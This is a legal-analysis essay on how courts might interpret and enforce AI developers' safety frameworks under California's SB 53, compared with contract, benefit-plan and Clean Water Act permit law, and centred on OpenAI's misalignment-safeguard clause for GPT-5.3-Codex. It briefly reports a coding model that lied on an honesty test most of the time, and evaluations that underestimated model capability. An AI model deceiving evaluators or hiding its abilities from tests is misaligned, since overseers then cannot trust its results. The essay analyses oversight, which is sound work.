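Under California's Civil Code, courts must follow the language of a contract if it is "clear and explicit". A framework is not really a contract, since nobody bargained for it. But a judge could still apply this rule to one, because SB 53 provides no method for interpreting frameworks and judges read most legal documents in much the same way.

Read alone, the safeguard item favours the Midas Project. "Require" is mandatory, and the drafters attached one condition, large-scale internal deployment, which suggests that they would have added a second if they had wanted one. OpenAI's best answer is the column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The row can fairly be read to mean that each safeguard responds to the risk described beside it, and that this risk arises only when hacking skill is combined with autonomy. On that reading, a model without autonomy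 needs no protection against the risk.

Appendix C.2 makes OpenAI's reading much harder to defend. It lists the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested proof is an evaluation showing that the model cannot act alone. This fits the Midas Project's reading, under which every model rated High in cybersecurity needs a case against misalignment, and proving a lack of autonomy is one way to make that case. On OpenAI's reading, the claim has almost no purpose, because a model without autonomy would never need the appendix. Under the Civil Code, courts must give effect to every part of a contract where they reasonably can, and judges apply the same principle to statutes.

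The appendix would also require OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy, whereas on the company's own reading it was enough to have no evidence of autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and was relying on proxy evaluations, whose reliability is a matter for experts. It could probably show that it had no evidence of autonomy, but not that the model lacked it. OpenAI would respond, correctly, that the appendix describes its examples as illustrative, but the duty itself is in the main table.

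Another part of the framework gives OpenAI's position some support. Long-range autonomy is listed in a separate table of capabilities that the company is still learning to measure. The "potential response" in that entry is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. The entry makes most sense if it covers only models that have long-range autonomy. Otherwise the GPT-5 series models that OpenAI treated as High in biology would have needed a report too. OpenAI could cite this as a sign that it always had the combination of autonomy and a High capability in mind. But if the entry already covered that combination, the company had less reason to write a separate item for cybersecurity.

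OpenAI might lose even on its own reading. The framework defines long-range autonomy in terms of carrying out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the cybersecurity part of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks from end to end, and that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The definition seems to require nothing more, except perhaps the ability to trick people when an attack depends on it. In OpenAI's favor, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

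Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argues more broadly that if OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is highly autonomous, it must treat the model as highly autonomous, as it did with hacking. The framework contains no such rule, though it would be a consistent policy and probably a wise one. OpenAI chose to be cautious about cybersecurity, and a court could not treat that choice as a promise to be equally cautious about autonomy.

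Both sides have paid little attention to the phrase "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define. Under it, the relevant date is when OpenAI's staff began using the model widely, not when customers got it. The company has said its Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment, so widespread internal use seems likely. A plaintiff would still need usage logs to prove it.

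The July attack raised a similar problem with the Critical threshold. Johnston told Nolan that a plain reading would put the models over the threshold, but he conceded that it mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. A careful judge would notice that the definition joins two alternatives with "OR", and that the other one does not mention severity. A model meets it if it can devise and execute novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The parties would then argue about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines its top cyber tier in nearly identical words, so a court could face this question directly under SB 53.

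Plain meaning is more decisive when a developer claims an exception it never wrote. Gallagher describes how xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. Unless the rule exempts such models, a judge could reject that argument without further evidence.

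### What OpenAI meant and what it did

California judges are unusually willing to look beyond the text. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor had promised to cover property damage arising from its work on a steam turbine. The contractor damaged the turbine and offered evidence that both parties had understood the promise to cover only other people's property. The trial judge refused to consider that evidence because the words seemed plain. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a court must consider outside evidence if it could prove a meaning to which the words are reasonably susceptible.

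OpenAI would therefore be able to explain what it meant. But the explanation in the system card would carry little weight by itself, because courts look for the intention people expressed and disregard what they privately intended. The company published its "intended meaning" almost ten months after the framework, on the day it released the model. Drafts and emails from early 2025 would be much better evidence. If they show the drafters discussing autonomy as a condition, OpenAI's position would be much stronger. If they show staff planning misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, they would nearly settle the dispute against OpenAI.

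Another Civil Code rule suits a framework well. A court must read an ambiguous promise in the sense in which the person making it believed, at the time, that the other side understood it. Here the other side would be the public. The April 2025 review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a little evidence of how the public understood the clause. It describes cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This is only one reader's understanding, but that reader had no stake in the later dispute.

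Past practice can also show what a promise meant, and courts give most weight to what people did before a dispute arose. OpenAI has almost no such record, because GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking came after the accusation, so consistency between the two releases helps the company very little. Its handling of earlier models rated High in biology might help more. If it never prepared misalignment reports for them, that would at least support its reading of the separate entry on autonomy.

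### Reading doubt against the author

If a contract remains unclear after all this, the court must, under the Civil Code, interpret it against whoever caused the uncertainty. This rule, known as *contra proferentem*, applies most strongly where one side wrote the whole document, as an insurer does. OpenAI wrote all of its framework, could have amended it at any time, and by its own account noticed the ambiguity before the release, so the rule clearly favours the Midas Project.

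OpenAI would respond that this is a rule for contracts, and that a state seeking penalties must first have given fair notice of what the law required. It could fairly add that the rule penalizes detail, since a developer that writes three vague sentences leaves less to interpret against it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but he accepts that enforcement would punish it for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A judge would probably use the rule only if the other arguments about a clause's meaning were evenly balanced.

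Pollution permits are a closer comparison, because a permit, like a framework under SB 53, gets its force from a statute. Federal courts read permits much as they read contracts. In *Piney Run Preservation Association v. County Commissioners* (2001), a federal appeals court held that plain language controls and that outside evidence matters only if the language is ambiguous. In that case, courts look mainly at what the agency that issued the permit meant and give very little weight to the permit holder's private understanding.

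A developer resembles both the issuer of a permit and its holder, since it writes the rules and must also obey them. OpenAI's intention would be central if a court treated the company as the issuer, but would hardly matter if the court treated it as the permit holder. The second approach is better. Courts care what an agency meant because the agency acts for the public and has no stake in whether the permit holder complied, and neither is true of OpenAI when it judges its own release. The comparison with permits therefore also favours the Midas Project, but only if the judge first rejects the idea that OpenAI is its own regulator.

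### When ambiguity becomes a question of fact

The judge decides, as a question of law, whether a clause can have more than one meaning. If it has only one, the judge applies it and can do so without a trial, on summary judgment. If it has more than one, the judge still chooses between them when nobody disputes the evidence from outside the text. If that evidence conflicts and the answer depends on which witnesses to believe, the meaning becomes a question of fact. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008), a royalty dispute, that a jury may then decide what a contract means.

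OpenAI's reading is weak but arguable, and almost all the evidence about what the clause's drafters discussed is in OpenAI's own files, so a judge would probably refuse to rule for either side early in a case. If OpenAI handed over the files and they contained nothing useful, the judge could interpret the clause from the text alone. The judge would then more likely than not adopt the Midas Project's reading, mainly because of the appendix, though the estimate of about two chances in three is only a guess. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex actually had long-range autonomy would be a question of fact on either reading.

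### When the framework leaves the decision to the developer

Many clauses are clear but leave the decision to the company. In the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage or merely allow an action, and reaches the conclusion in its title. When a plaintiff claims that such a decision was wrong, the court must choose a standard of review, meaning how far it will defer to the company's decision.

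American law on employee benefit plans offers the closest model. An employer writes a plan, and the employer or insurer that will have to pay claims often also decides who qualifies. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. Bruch* (1989), Firestone had sold its plastics division, and workers who kept their jobs under the new owner claimed severance pay. Firestone, which both ran and funded the plan, refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should decide such claims without deference to the administrator, unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to determine eligibility or interpret the terms. If it does, a court overturns the decision only for abuse of that discretion, which roughly means the decision was unreasonable.

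Under *Firestone*, a court would first look for a grant of discretion in the framework. Some clauses require judgment without granting the developer discretion. Google, for example, promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said its existing evaluations covered the new version, and later said it had run additional ones. If the framework doesn't say that Google decides what is material, a judge could decide that herself, and would probably find the increase material.

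The Preparedness Framework grants discretion only over specific questions. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination "in cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered" and also judges capabilities and safeguards. But OpenAI does not give the group, or anyone else, a general power to decide what the framework's words mean. Under *Firestone*, a court would therefore owe no deference to OpenAI's interpretation of the misalignment clause, but might owe some to its finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that finding.

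The Supreme Court considered conflicts of interest more fully in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008). MetLife decided claims under an employee disability plan and paid the successful ones itself. It had encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to tell the Social Security Administration that she could do no work. When she won, MetLife received most of the back payment. It then decided that she could do desk work and stopped paying her. The Court held that judges should still defer to an administrator with such a conflict, but should treat the conflict as one factor in deciding whether it abused its discretion. The conflict counts for more if the circumstances suggest that it affected the decision, and less if the company took steps to prevent this, such as separating the people who decide claims from those who manage its finances.

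OpenAI's conflict is at least as serious as MetLife's. Its leadership profits from releasing a model, appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, and one of its committees can review them, which reduces the conflict a little. OpenAI also took positions that resemble MetLife's inconsistent ones. It advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to "take on long-running tasks" while maintaining that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have triggered safeguards. Both statements can be true, because long coding tasks are not cyberattacks, but a judge would want to know whether the people who assessed autonomy had considered the advertising.

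Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that its old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher), though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Courts applying *Glenn* would treat such pressure as a reason to examine the records more closely, even if nobody had acted dishonestly.

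### Good faith

Contract law leads to a similar result. In California, a party with discretion over someone else's rights must use it in good faith. The state's supreme court stated this rule and showed its limits in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992). A lease allowed the landlord to end it if the tenant asked to sublet. The landlord did so to get the higher rent for itself, and the court found no breach because the lease expressly permitted it. By the same logic, a developer that reserves the right to deploy a model "at our sole discretion" has probably made an unenforceable promise.

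Most framework clauses are less blunt, and for those the older case of *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958) is more useful. Under *Mattei*, when a clause depends on one party's satisfaction, that party only has to be honest if the matter is one of taste or complex personal judgment. The party must also be reasonable if the matter is commercial quality or whether something works. Whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with a cyberattack sounds like a question of whether something works. A developer would reply that predicting catastrophic risk involves too many uncertain factors for a court to require more than honesty. A plaintiff could win under the reasonableness test by showing that no competent safety team would have accepted the evidence, but under the honesty test she would need something like a message in which the decision-maker admitted to not believing it.

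### Should a developer get the deference an agency gets?

Government agencies also interpret their own rules, and federal courts sometimes defer to their readings. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran challenged how the Department of Veterans Affairs had read one of its own regulations when it refused to backdate his disability benefits. The Supreme Court kept this form of deference but limited it to rules that are still genuinely ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, be its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment. A court should not defer to an excuse made up afterward or to a new reading that surprises people.

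OpenAI's note would meet some of these conditions. The company published it officially, it concerns a technical subject, and it appeared before the Midas Project's accusation, so it was not an argument invented for a lawsuit. But it also appeared on the same day as the conduct it excused, and it surprised people who had relied on the earlier wording. More importantly, *Kisor* presumes that when Congress gives an agency power to make rules, it also wants the agency to resolve their ambiguities. An agency also answers to elected officials and makes many of its rules after public comment. A developer has the expertise, but it lacks the delegated power, the political accountability and the public process. *Kisor* also does not bind a California court applying state law. Under *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), California courts weigh an agency's interpretation according to factors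 such as how carefully senior officials considered it and how long the agency has held it, and OpenAI's interpretation was new.

There is still a reasonable argument for giving developers some deference. Judges know far less than developers do about testing models, and strict review would give developers more reason to promise less. The Supreme Court has made a similar point about employee benefit plans, which employers do not have to offer. But courts trust the decisions of the people who run these plans partly because they have a legal duty to act for the employees, and developers owe the public no such duty. And if a developer could decide after the event what its own framework means, SB 53's requirement to "comply with" it would mean very little.

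A court should therefore decide for itself what a framework means, and defer only to technical findings that the framework assigns to a particular person or group. Even then, the developer should have to show that this person or group made the finding before the deadline, had seen the relevant test results, and gave reasons. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would need a dated record showing that the Safety Advisory Group considered long-range autonomy and explained why weak proxy evaluations were good enough. If the group did that, a judge should probably accept its conclusion even if the judge disagreed with it. If the note in the system card was the first written discussion of autonomy, the court would have no earlier decision to defer to.

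Developers could try to avoid this by giving themselves the power to interpret every term, as many employers did after *Firestone*. Since 2012, California's Insurance Code has voided such clauses in life and disability insurance policies that cover the state's residents. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so a court would have to decide whether a developer that writes its own legal duty can also reserve the right to interpret it.

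## How do courts decide whether a pollution permit was broken?

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bans the discharge of pollutants into American waters without a permit. Judges applying it have spent half a century deciding whether companies did what a technical document required. Some permit conditions are numeric limits, such as a maximum number of milligrams of zinc per litre of waste water. Others are narrative limits, which are expressed in words, such as a ban on visible oil. The government can sue over a breach of either kind, and private citizens can sue if the government hasn't already. When the limit is numeric, plaintiffs often win without a trial, because most of the difficult questions were settled before anyone sued.

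### From the agency's number to summary judgment

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or a state agency running an approved programme, sets the limits in a permit. For most industries it starts from what good treatment equipment can achieve, and it adds stricter limits if a particular river would otherwise be too dirty. A polluter that objects to a limit has to say so when it is set, so a judge in an enforcement case doesn't have to decide whether the limit is sensible. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987), Union Oil blamed heavy winter rain for about fifty breaches of its refinery's limits and wanted to use the defence of "upset", which covers exceptional incidents beyond a polluter's control. Its permit contained no such defence, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the company should have asked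 the state water board for one years earlier.

The permit also specifies where and how often the polluter takes samples, how a laboratory analyses them, and how the results are calculated. In *Atlantic States Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the definitions in a poultry plant's permit. The daily maximum was the highest sample result in a day. The "daily average", despite its name, was the mean of all the samples taken in a calendar month. The limit on this average is usually much lower than the limit on the daily maximum, because steady moderate pollution can do as much harm as one large discharge.

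The polluter tests its own waste water and sends the results to the agency in discharge monitoring reports. A company official certifies each report under penalty of law, and knowingly falsifying one is a crime. To prove a violation, a plaintiff compares the reports with the permit, lists every reading above a limit and asks for summary judgment. In the Tyson case, the environmental group needed little other evidence. The Eleventh Circuit held that the company's reports "conclusively establish" continuing violations and ordered the trial judge to grant summary judgment on liability.

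A court can find that a polluter broke its permit limits because it failed to report. The Sierra Club sued Simkins Industries, whose Maryland paper mill had not filed its quarterly reports. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1987), the judge could not tell whether the mill had met its quarterly averages and held that the company had to prove that it had. The company could not, so the judge treated it as having broken the limits for the whole three-year period. An appeals court affirmed the $977,000 penalty, according to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice.

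Courts have also made polluters fill smaller gaps in the evidence. In *Chesapeake Bay Foundation Inc v. Gwaltney of Smithfield Ltd* (1986), Gwaltney, a pork processor, had reported 13 breaches of daily limits without giving the exact dates, and the breaches could have fallen on as few as seven days. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, presumed 13 separate days because only Gwaltney had the records that could show otherwise.

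An AI developer also tests itself, but the other steps in this sequence are missing. No agency chose the scores at which OpenAI suspects a model has reached a new tier of danger, and the company can change both the scores and the tests. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, but prescribes no test or scale. A plaintiff usually can't establish a breach just by comparing that summary with the framework. A proposal for numeric limits on AI would need to include an agreed method of measurement.

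The decision against Simkins could still be useful in a framework case. If a developer promised an evaluation and has no record of running it, a judge could reasonably infer that it never did. The Maryland judge inferred that the mill had polluted too much, but a judge would be much less likely to infer that the developer's model was dangerous. The Clean Water Act makes permit holders responsible for monitoring their compliance with an existing limit, whereas a framework may not set a limit that the missing test would have checked.

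### What strict liability does

Liability under the Clean Water Act is strict, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the polluter intended the violation or was careless. Tyson bought the poultry plant in May 1986 with a treatment system that one of its own employees called inadequate and in poor repair. It spent more than $2.5 million on a new one, which was fully working by February 1988. The trial judge thought it would be unjust to penalise a company that had acted in good faith. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed, because Tyson could have stopped production until the plant could comply. Tyson had instead kept the plant running, possibly saving over $400,000 in operating costs, so it had to pay some penalty, although its good faith could reduce the amount.

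Rare mistakes also count as violations. The trial judge in the Union Oil case had excused a few small excesses as unusual human errors among many acceptable readings. The Ninth Circuit found no exception in the Clean Water Act for rare violations, and remarked that the legal system would be quite different if courts judged people's behaviour in aggregate.

SB 53's duty to comply with a framework appears to be strict in the same way, since it has no good-faith defence. But strict liability would help a plaintiff less there than in a permit case. The plaintiff wouldn't have to prove what the company was thinking, but would still have to prove a violation. In a permit case, a laboratory's zinc measurement largely settles whether there was one. If a framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a court would still have to decide whether they did, which is most of the case.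 And if a clause makes compliance depend on whether the developer was satisfied with its safeguards, the developer's state of mind becomes relevant again, even if the statute imposes strict liability.

### How one monthly average becomes thirty violations

Suppose a permit limits zinc to 1.0 milligrams per litre as a monthly average and 2.0 as a daily maximum. In June the factory takes four samples, which contain 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. No sample exceeds the daily maximum, but the average is 1.1, which is over the monthly limit and enough to prove a violation. The number of violations is less obvious, because the act sets penalties by the day and a monthly average doesn't belong to any particular day.

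Amoco used this difficulty to argue that it owed nothing for exceeding its monthly average limits. In *United States v. Amoco Oil Co* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri rejected the argument and counted every day of each month in violation. Gwaltney, the pork processor, proposed counting each such month as one day, which the Fourth Circuit also rejected. The court considered a plant that stays just below its daily maximum all month. Because Gwaltney's daily limits were about twice its monthly ones, that plant would far exceed its monthly limit but face only one day's penalty. A plant that went just above the daily maximum every day would face thirty days' penalties for almost the same amount of pollution. The court thought it more sensible to count every day in both cases and let the judge choose a suitable penalty below the resulting maximum.

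On that approach, Gwaltney had 653 days of violation from the 22 months in which it broke a monthly limit, plus 13 from breaches of daily limits, for a total of 666. The maximum penalty was then $10,000 a day, so it could have owed $6.66 million. The trial judge imposed $1,285,322. The Supreme Court vacated the Fourth Circuit's judgment in 1987 on a different point, whether citizens may sue over violations that have entirely ended. The Eleventh Circuit adopted the same method of counting in the Tyson case, but added that a judge who has counted a whole month for one pollutant should not also count daily violations for that pollutant in the same month.

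The maximum penalty is now $68,445 a day for each violation, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. That figure dates from January 2025. Agencies normally raise it every year, but the White House budget director, Russell Vought, explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026) that a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the inflation data the law requires. For the invented zinc violation, the maximum is 30 × $68,445, or $2,053,350. If June counted as one day of violation, it would be $68,445.

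The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, treats the thirty-day count only as a maximum. In *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation* (2004), it doubted that Congress wanted the penalty for a slightly high average to be up to thirty times the penalty for the worst possible discharge on a single day. It told trial judges to compare the harm from the high average with the harm from single-day discharges, and to consider whether penalties for daily violations had already punished the conduct. In the zinc example, there would be no daily penalties to consider, but the excess was small, so a judge would probably set a penalty far below $2 million.

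All these methods rely on the permit to state the period over which the polluter must measure. Most framework clauses don't state one, so violations of a framework are much harder to count.

### When the polluter says its own number is wrong

Numeric limits can still lead to long disputes. Union Oil claimed that seven of the violations in its own reports resulted from sampling errors. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this, holding that a company "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error". Congress had wanted enforcement to involve narrow questions of fact, and the court expected countless hours of extra litigation if polluters could reopen their reports. Citizens who sued based on public reports would also take a considerable risk, since the company might hold evidence that made the reports meaningless. The court was most concerned that the defence would reward careless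 laboratories.

In 1988 the Supreme Court vacated that judgment too, after its ruling on past violations in Gwaltney's case. The Ninth Circuit reinstated its decision that July on the condition that the Sierra Club prove violations were continuing or reasonably likely to recur, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of Cal* (1988). The reinstated decision kept the rule on sampling error.

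Allegheny Ludlum, a steelmaker in western Pennsylvania, had a better excuse. It had reported excess zinc for years and said it could not find the cause. In 1996 it split samples of its wastewater between its own laboratory and two outside ones, which agreed with each other and found much less zinc. The company then sent the outside laboratories samples that its own staff had already digested, or treated with chemicals to prepare them for analysis. This time the outside results were high too. The fault therefore lay in the digestion, and the company blamed a contaminated reagent. After it changed the reagent, it reported no more excess zinc.

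The Third Circuit held that the trial judge should have let the jury consider this evidence. A report of a violation is enough to support the government's case, but it isn't conclusive. Under strict liability, the government doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, but it must still convince the jury that the company discharged too much. The court limited its ruling to companies that had reported more pollution than they discharged. A company that reported too little and then blamed its laboratory would only be saying that it hadn't known about its violation, which is no defence.

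The Third Circuit's rule is fairer than the Ninth Circuit's but takes more work to apply. The United States sued Allegheny Ludlum in 1995. A jury trial in 2001 lasted about four weeks and produced a mixed verdict, and in 2004 the appeals court sent parts of the case back to the trial court. Some trial courts that allow the defence have limited it by requiring direct evidence. The Third Circuit described one case in which a company lost because it had stated in its letters only that it "felt" and "believed" that errors had occurred.

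The distinction between reporting too much and too little would be useful in an AI case. Suppose a model reaches a warning score on a hacking test, and the developer later discovers that the answers were in the model's training data. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, the developer should be allowed to prove that the score exaggerated the model's ability. Now suppose the score stayed low because the test was too weak to bring out the model's full ability. If the framework forbids releasing a model with that ability, the low score does not excuse the release. If the developer promised only to run the test and act on the result, it has probably kept its promise. Underestimating a model's ability is the more worrying error, and it has already happened. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do.

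Allegheny Ludlum could also settle the matter by having another laboratory test its water, because chemists agree on what a concentration of zinc is and how to measure it. A developer can ask an outside laboratory to repeat a hacking test, but a second score would not show whether the model gives attackers "sufficient uplift" unless the two laboratories first agreed on what score counts as sufficient.

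### Limits written in words

A narrative limit, which is stated in words rather than numbers, can be as easy to apply as a numeric one if anyone who looks can tell whether it has been broken. Union Oil's permit banned visible oil on the water. Observers had seen oil near one of the company's monitoring stations, but Union Oil argued that nobody had shown there was any on San Pablo Bay. The permit covered "the waters of the state", not only the bay, so the Ninth Circuit found four violations as a matter of law.

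Most disputes concern broader words. In *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994), a city and a local utility wanted to divert water from the Dosewallips River to generate electricity. Washington State had designated the river as fish habitat and required a minimum flow of between 100 and 200 cubic feet per second, depending on the season, to protect salmon and steelhead. The city and utility argued that the state could enforce only specific criteria, and that a goal such as fish habitat was too open-ended to enforce. The Supreme Court disagreed. It pointed out that criteria, such as a ban on toxic substances in harmful amounts, were often open-ended too, and that officials had to translate both goals and criteria into specific limits for each project.

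In *PUD No. 1*, the state had already worked out how much water salmon need, so the Supreme Court did not have to. No one had turned the standards into numbers in *Northwest Environmental Advocates v. City of Portland* (1995). Portland's sewers carried rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, which overflowed into local rivers in wet weather. The city's permit banned discharges that would violate Oregon's water quality standards. The Ninth Circuit had decided in 1993 that citizens could not enforce such a condition, but it reversed itself after *PUD No. 1*. A plaintiff could now sue over a broad condition without waiting for an agency to turn it into a number, but would have to prove what the overflow did to the river.

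The Supreme Court rejected conditions of this type thirty years later, in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025). San Francisco also has combined sewers, and its Oceanside plant discharges into the Pacific. As the National Law Review describes the dispute, one condition of the city's permit banned discharges that contributed to a violation of water quality standards, and another banned discharges that created pollution or a nuisance as defined by California law. The city objected that it could not control the quality of the ocean. EPA replied that it needed such conditions when a permit holder did not give it enough information to write more precise ones.

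The Court held by five votes to four that EPA had no power to impose these "end-result" requirements. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025) explains that the agency must specify the steps that will protect the water and cannot make the permit holder responsible for the water's quality. The act authorises any "limitation" necessary to meet water quality standards, and Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, took the word to mean a restriction imposed from outside, which the agency has to define. He also relied on history. Before 1972, officials who found dirty water had to trace the pollution to whoever caused it, and Congress abandoned that system because it worked badly. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City and County of San Francisco* (2025) notes the weight that the majority gave to this history.

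The rest of the majority's argument concerned fairness. The act's "permit shield" treats anyone who complies with a permit as complying with most of the act. Alito thought end-result requirements would make the shield worthless, because a city could follow every specific instruction and "nevertheless face crushing penalties" if the water was still dirty (quoted in the Daily Journal's *Supreme Court limits EPA authority over water quality standards*). The majority also found no fair way to divide the blame when several polluters discharge into the same water.

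Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by the three liberal justices, would have upheld the conditions. She argued that a restriction is still a limitation even if the person subject to it has to work out how to comply, according to the extract in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. San Francisco could discharge only if it kept the water up to standard, and the city had to plan how to do so. She also warned that the decision "may make it harder for the agency to issue the permits" that cities and businesses need (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). If EPA lacks the information to write precise steps, it may have to delay or refuse a permit that it could once have granted with a general condition.

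Barrett has the better argument about what counts as a limit. If a landlord tells a tenant not to disturb the neighbours, most people would call that a limit, even though the tenant has to work out how loud is too loud. The majority's point about the permit shield is stronger, because the shield seems to give little protection to a city that has to guarantee the ocean's water quality.

Under the ruling, EPA can still tell a city in words to follow particular practices, keep records or maintain its equipment. San Francisco's main argument was that EPA could not use narrative limits of any kind, but eight of the nine justices, all except Neil Gorsuch, rejected it (SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). In April, the Ninth Circuit (2025) struck out the two disputed conditions and sent the permit back to the agency.

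The decision concerns only what a federal agency may impose under one statute, so it does not prevent anyone from enforcing an AI framework. OpenAI's promise to minimise risk sufficiently is an end-result requirement it set for itself, so it could hardly object that an agency had left it to guess how to comply. The fairness argument also has less force because SB 53 has no equivalent of the permit shield, and a developer that follows its framework perfectly can still face a nuisance claim.

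Alito's concern about shared blame also applies to AI developers. If attackers used models from three companies, a court would struggle to decide which one had contributed to the harm. It would be easier to prove that one of the companies had skipped a promised test before release, just as it is easier to measure what comes out of a pipe than to explain why a bay is dirty. Nobody can sample the risk that remains after a developer applies its safeguards the way they can sample water in a bay, so an end-result promise in a framework is harder to check than the end-result permit requirements the Court struck down.

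### Plans that the polluter writes

Rain that runs off streets, farms and industrial yards carries pollutants in amounts that vary with the weather and the site. Agencies have struggled to write numeric limits for this pollution, so they often let the polluter write a plan and then require it to follow that plan. This is the part of water law that most resembles SB 53.

Two appeals courts have found that agencies gave polluters too much freedom. *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003) concerned small towns whose storm drains empty into rivers. EPA let each town choose its own control measures, file a notice describing them, and then begin discharging under a general permit, which covers many polluters. The Clean Water Act requires towns to reduce pollution "to the maximum extent practicable", but no official had to check whether a town's measures would do that. The Ninth Circuit held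 that a regulator must meaningfully review each town's measures. Without a review, a town could misunderstand or misrepresent its situation and set itself a much easier task than the act required. The court also held that the public must be able to see the notices and ask for a hearing.

*Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2005) concerned large livestock farms, which spread manure on their fields as fertiliser. If a farm spreads more than the crops can absorb, the rest washes into streams. EPA required each farm to write a plan that set its own rates for spreading manure, but no agency had to read the plan, and its terms did not become part of the permit. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the rates were themselves limits on pollution. The permitting agency therefore had to review them, include them in the permit, and give the public a chance to comment on them.

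The Seventh Circuit was less strict in a 2005 case brought by oil and gas producers and an environmental group. It held that plans for controlling runoff from building sites were neither permits nor permit applications, so the act did not require public hearings on them.

The courts were enforcing the Clean Water Act, and California's legislature was free to let developers write safety frameworks that no official approves, so none of this makes a framework invalid. But the objection in the 2003 case fits SB 53 well, because a developer can misjudge its situation, or describe it too favourably, and set itself easy requirements. A judge may be the first outsider with the power to examine the framework, years after the developer wrote it and probably after something has gone wrong.

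In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Southwest Marine* (2000), environmental groups sued a company that repaired ships on San Diego Bay, where rain could wash paint, metal and blasting grit from the yard into the water. The company's permits required it to write plans for preventing this and to carry them out. After a trial without a jury, the judge found both the plans and the company's efforts to follow them inadequate, imposed a penalty of $799,000, and ordered the company to test the water near the yard, including the thin layer at the surface. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the judgment. The plaintiffs had to prove at trial what conditions in the yard were like and what a proper plan would have contained, whereas the group that sued Tyson could simply compare a report with a permit.

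Numbers can make such a trial easier even if they are not limits. General permits for industrial stormwater often include benchmarks, pollutant levels above which a site's controls may not be working. Exceeding a benchmark is not itself a violation, but in *Santa Monica Baykeeper v. Kramer Metals* (2009), a federal judge in California treated repeated or large excesses as evidence that a scrap metal company had not adopted the control measures its permit required. OpenAI's warning scores could provide similar evidence in a case about a safety framework.

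A stormwater permit sets a standard that the polluter did not write, usually that it must use the best controls that are available and affordable. A court can therefore decide that a company followed its own stormwater plan and still broke the law, because the plan was too weak. Under California's SB 53, a court could penalise a developer for leaving a required subject out of its framework, but it would have no outside standard for deciding that a complete framework was too weak. The comparison below uses California's version of the duty. Illinois also requires outside audits, but the auditor does not set the developer's thresholds.

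| | Permit limit | Polluter-written plan | AI safety framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the duty** | EPA or a state agency | The polluter, to meet a standard in the permit | The developer, on subjects listed in the act |
| **Who approved it** | The agency, after public comment | An agency for town stormwater programmes and large farms; often nobody for industrial and building sites | Nobody outside the company |
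| **How it is measured** | Numeric limits: samples taken by a fixed method. Narrative limits: observation or expert evidence | Inspections, maintenance records and samples, sometimes compared with benchmarks | Mostly the developer's own evaluations and judgment, by methods it can change |
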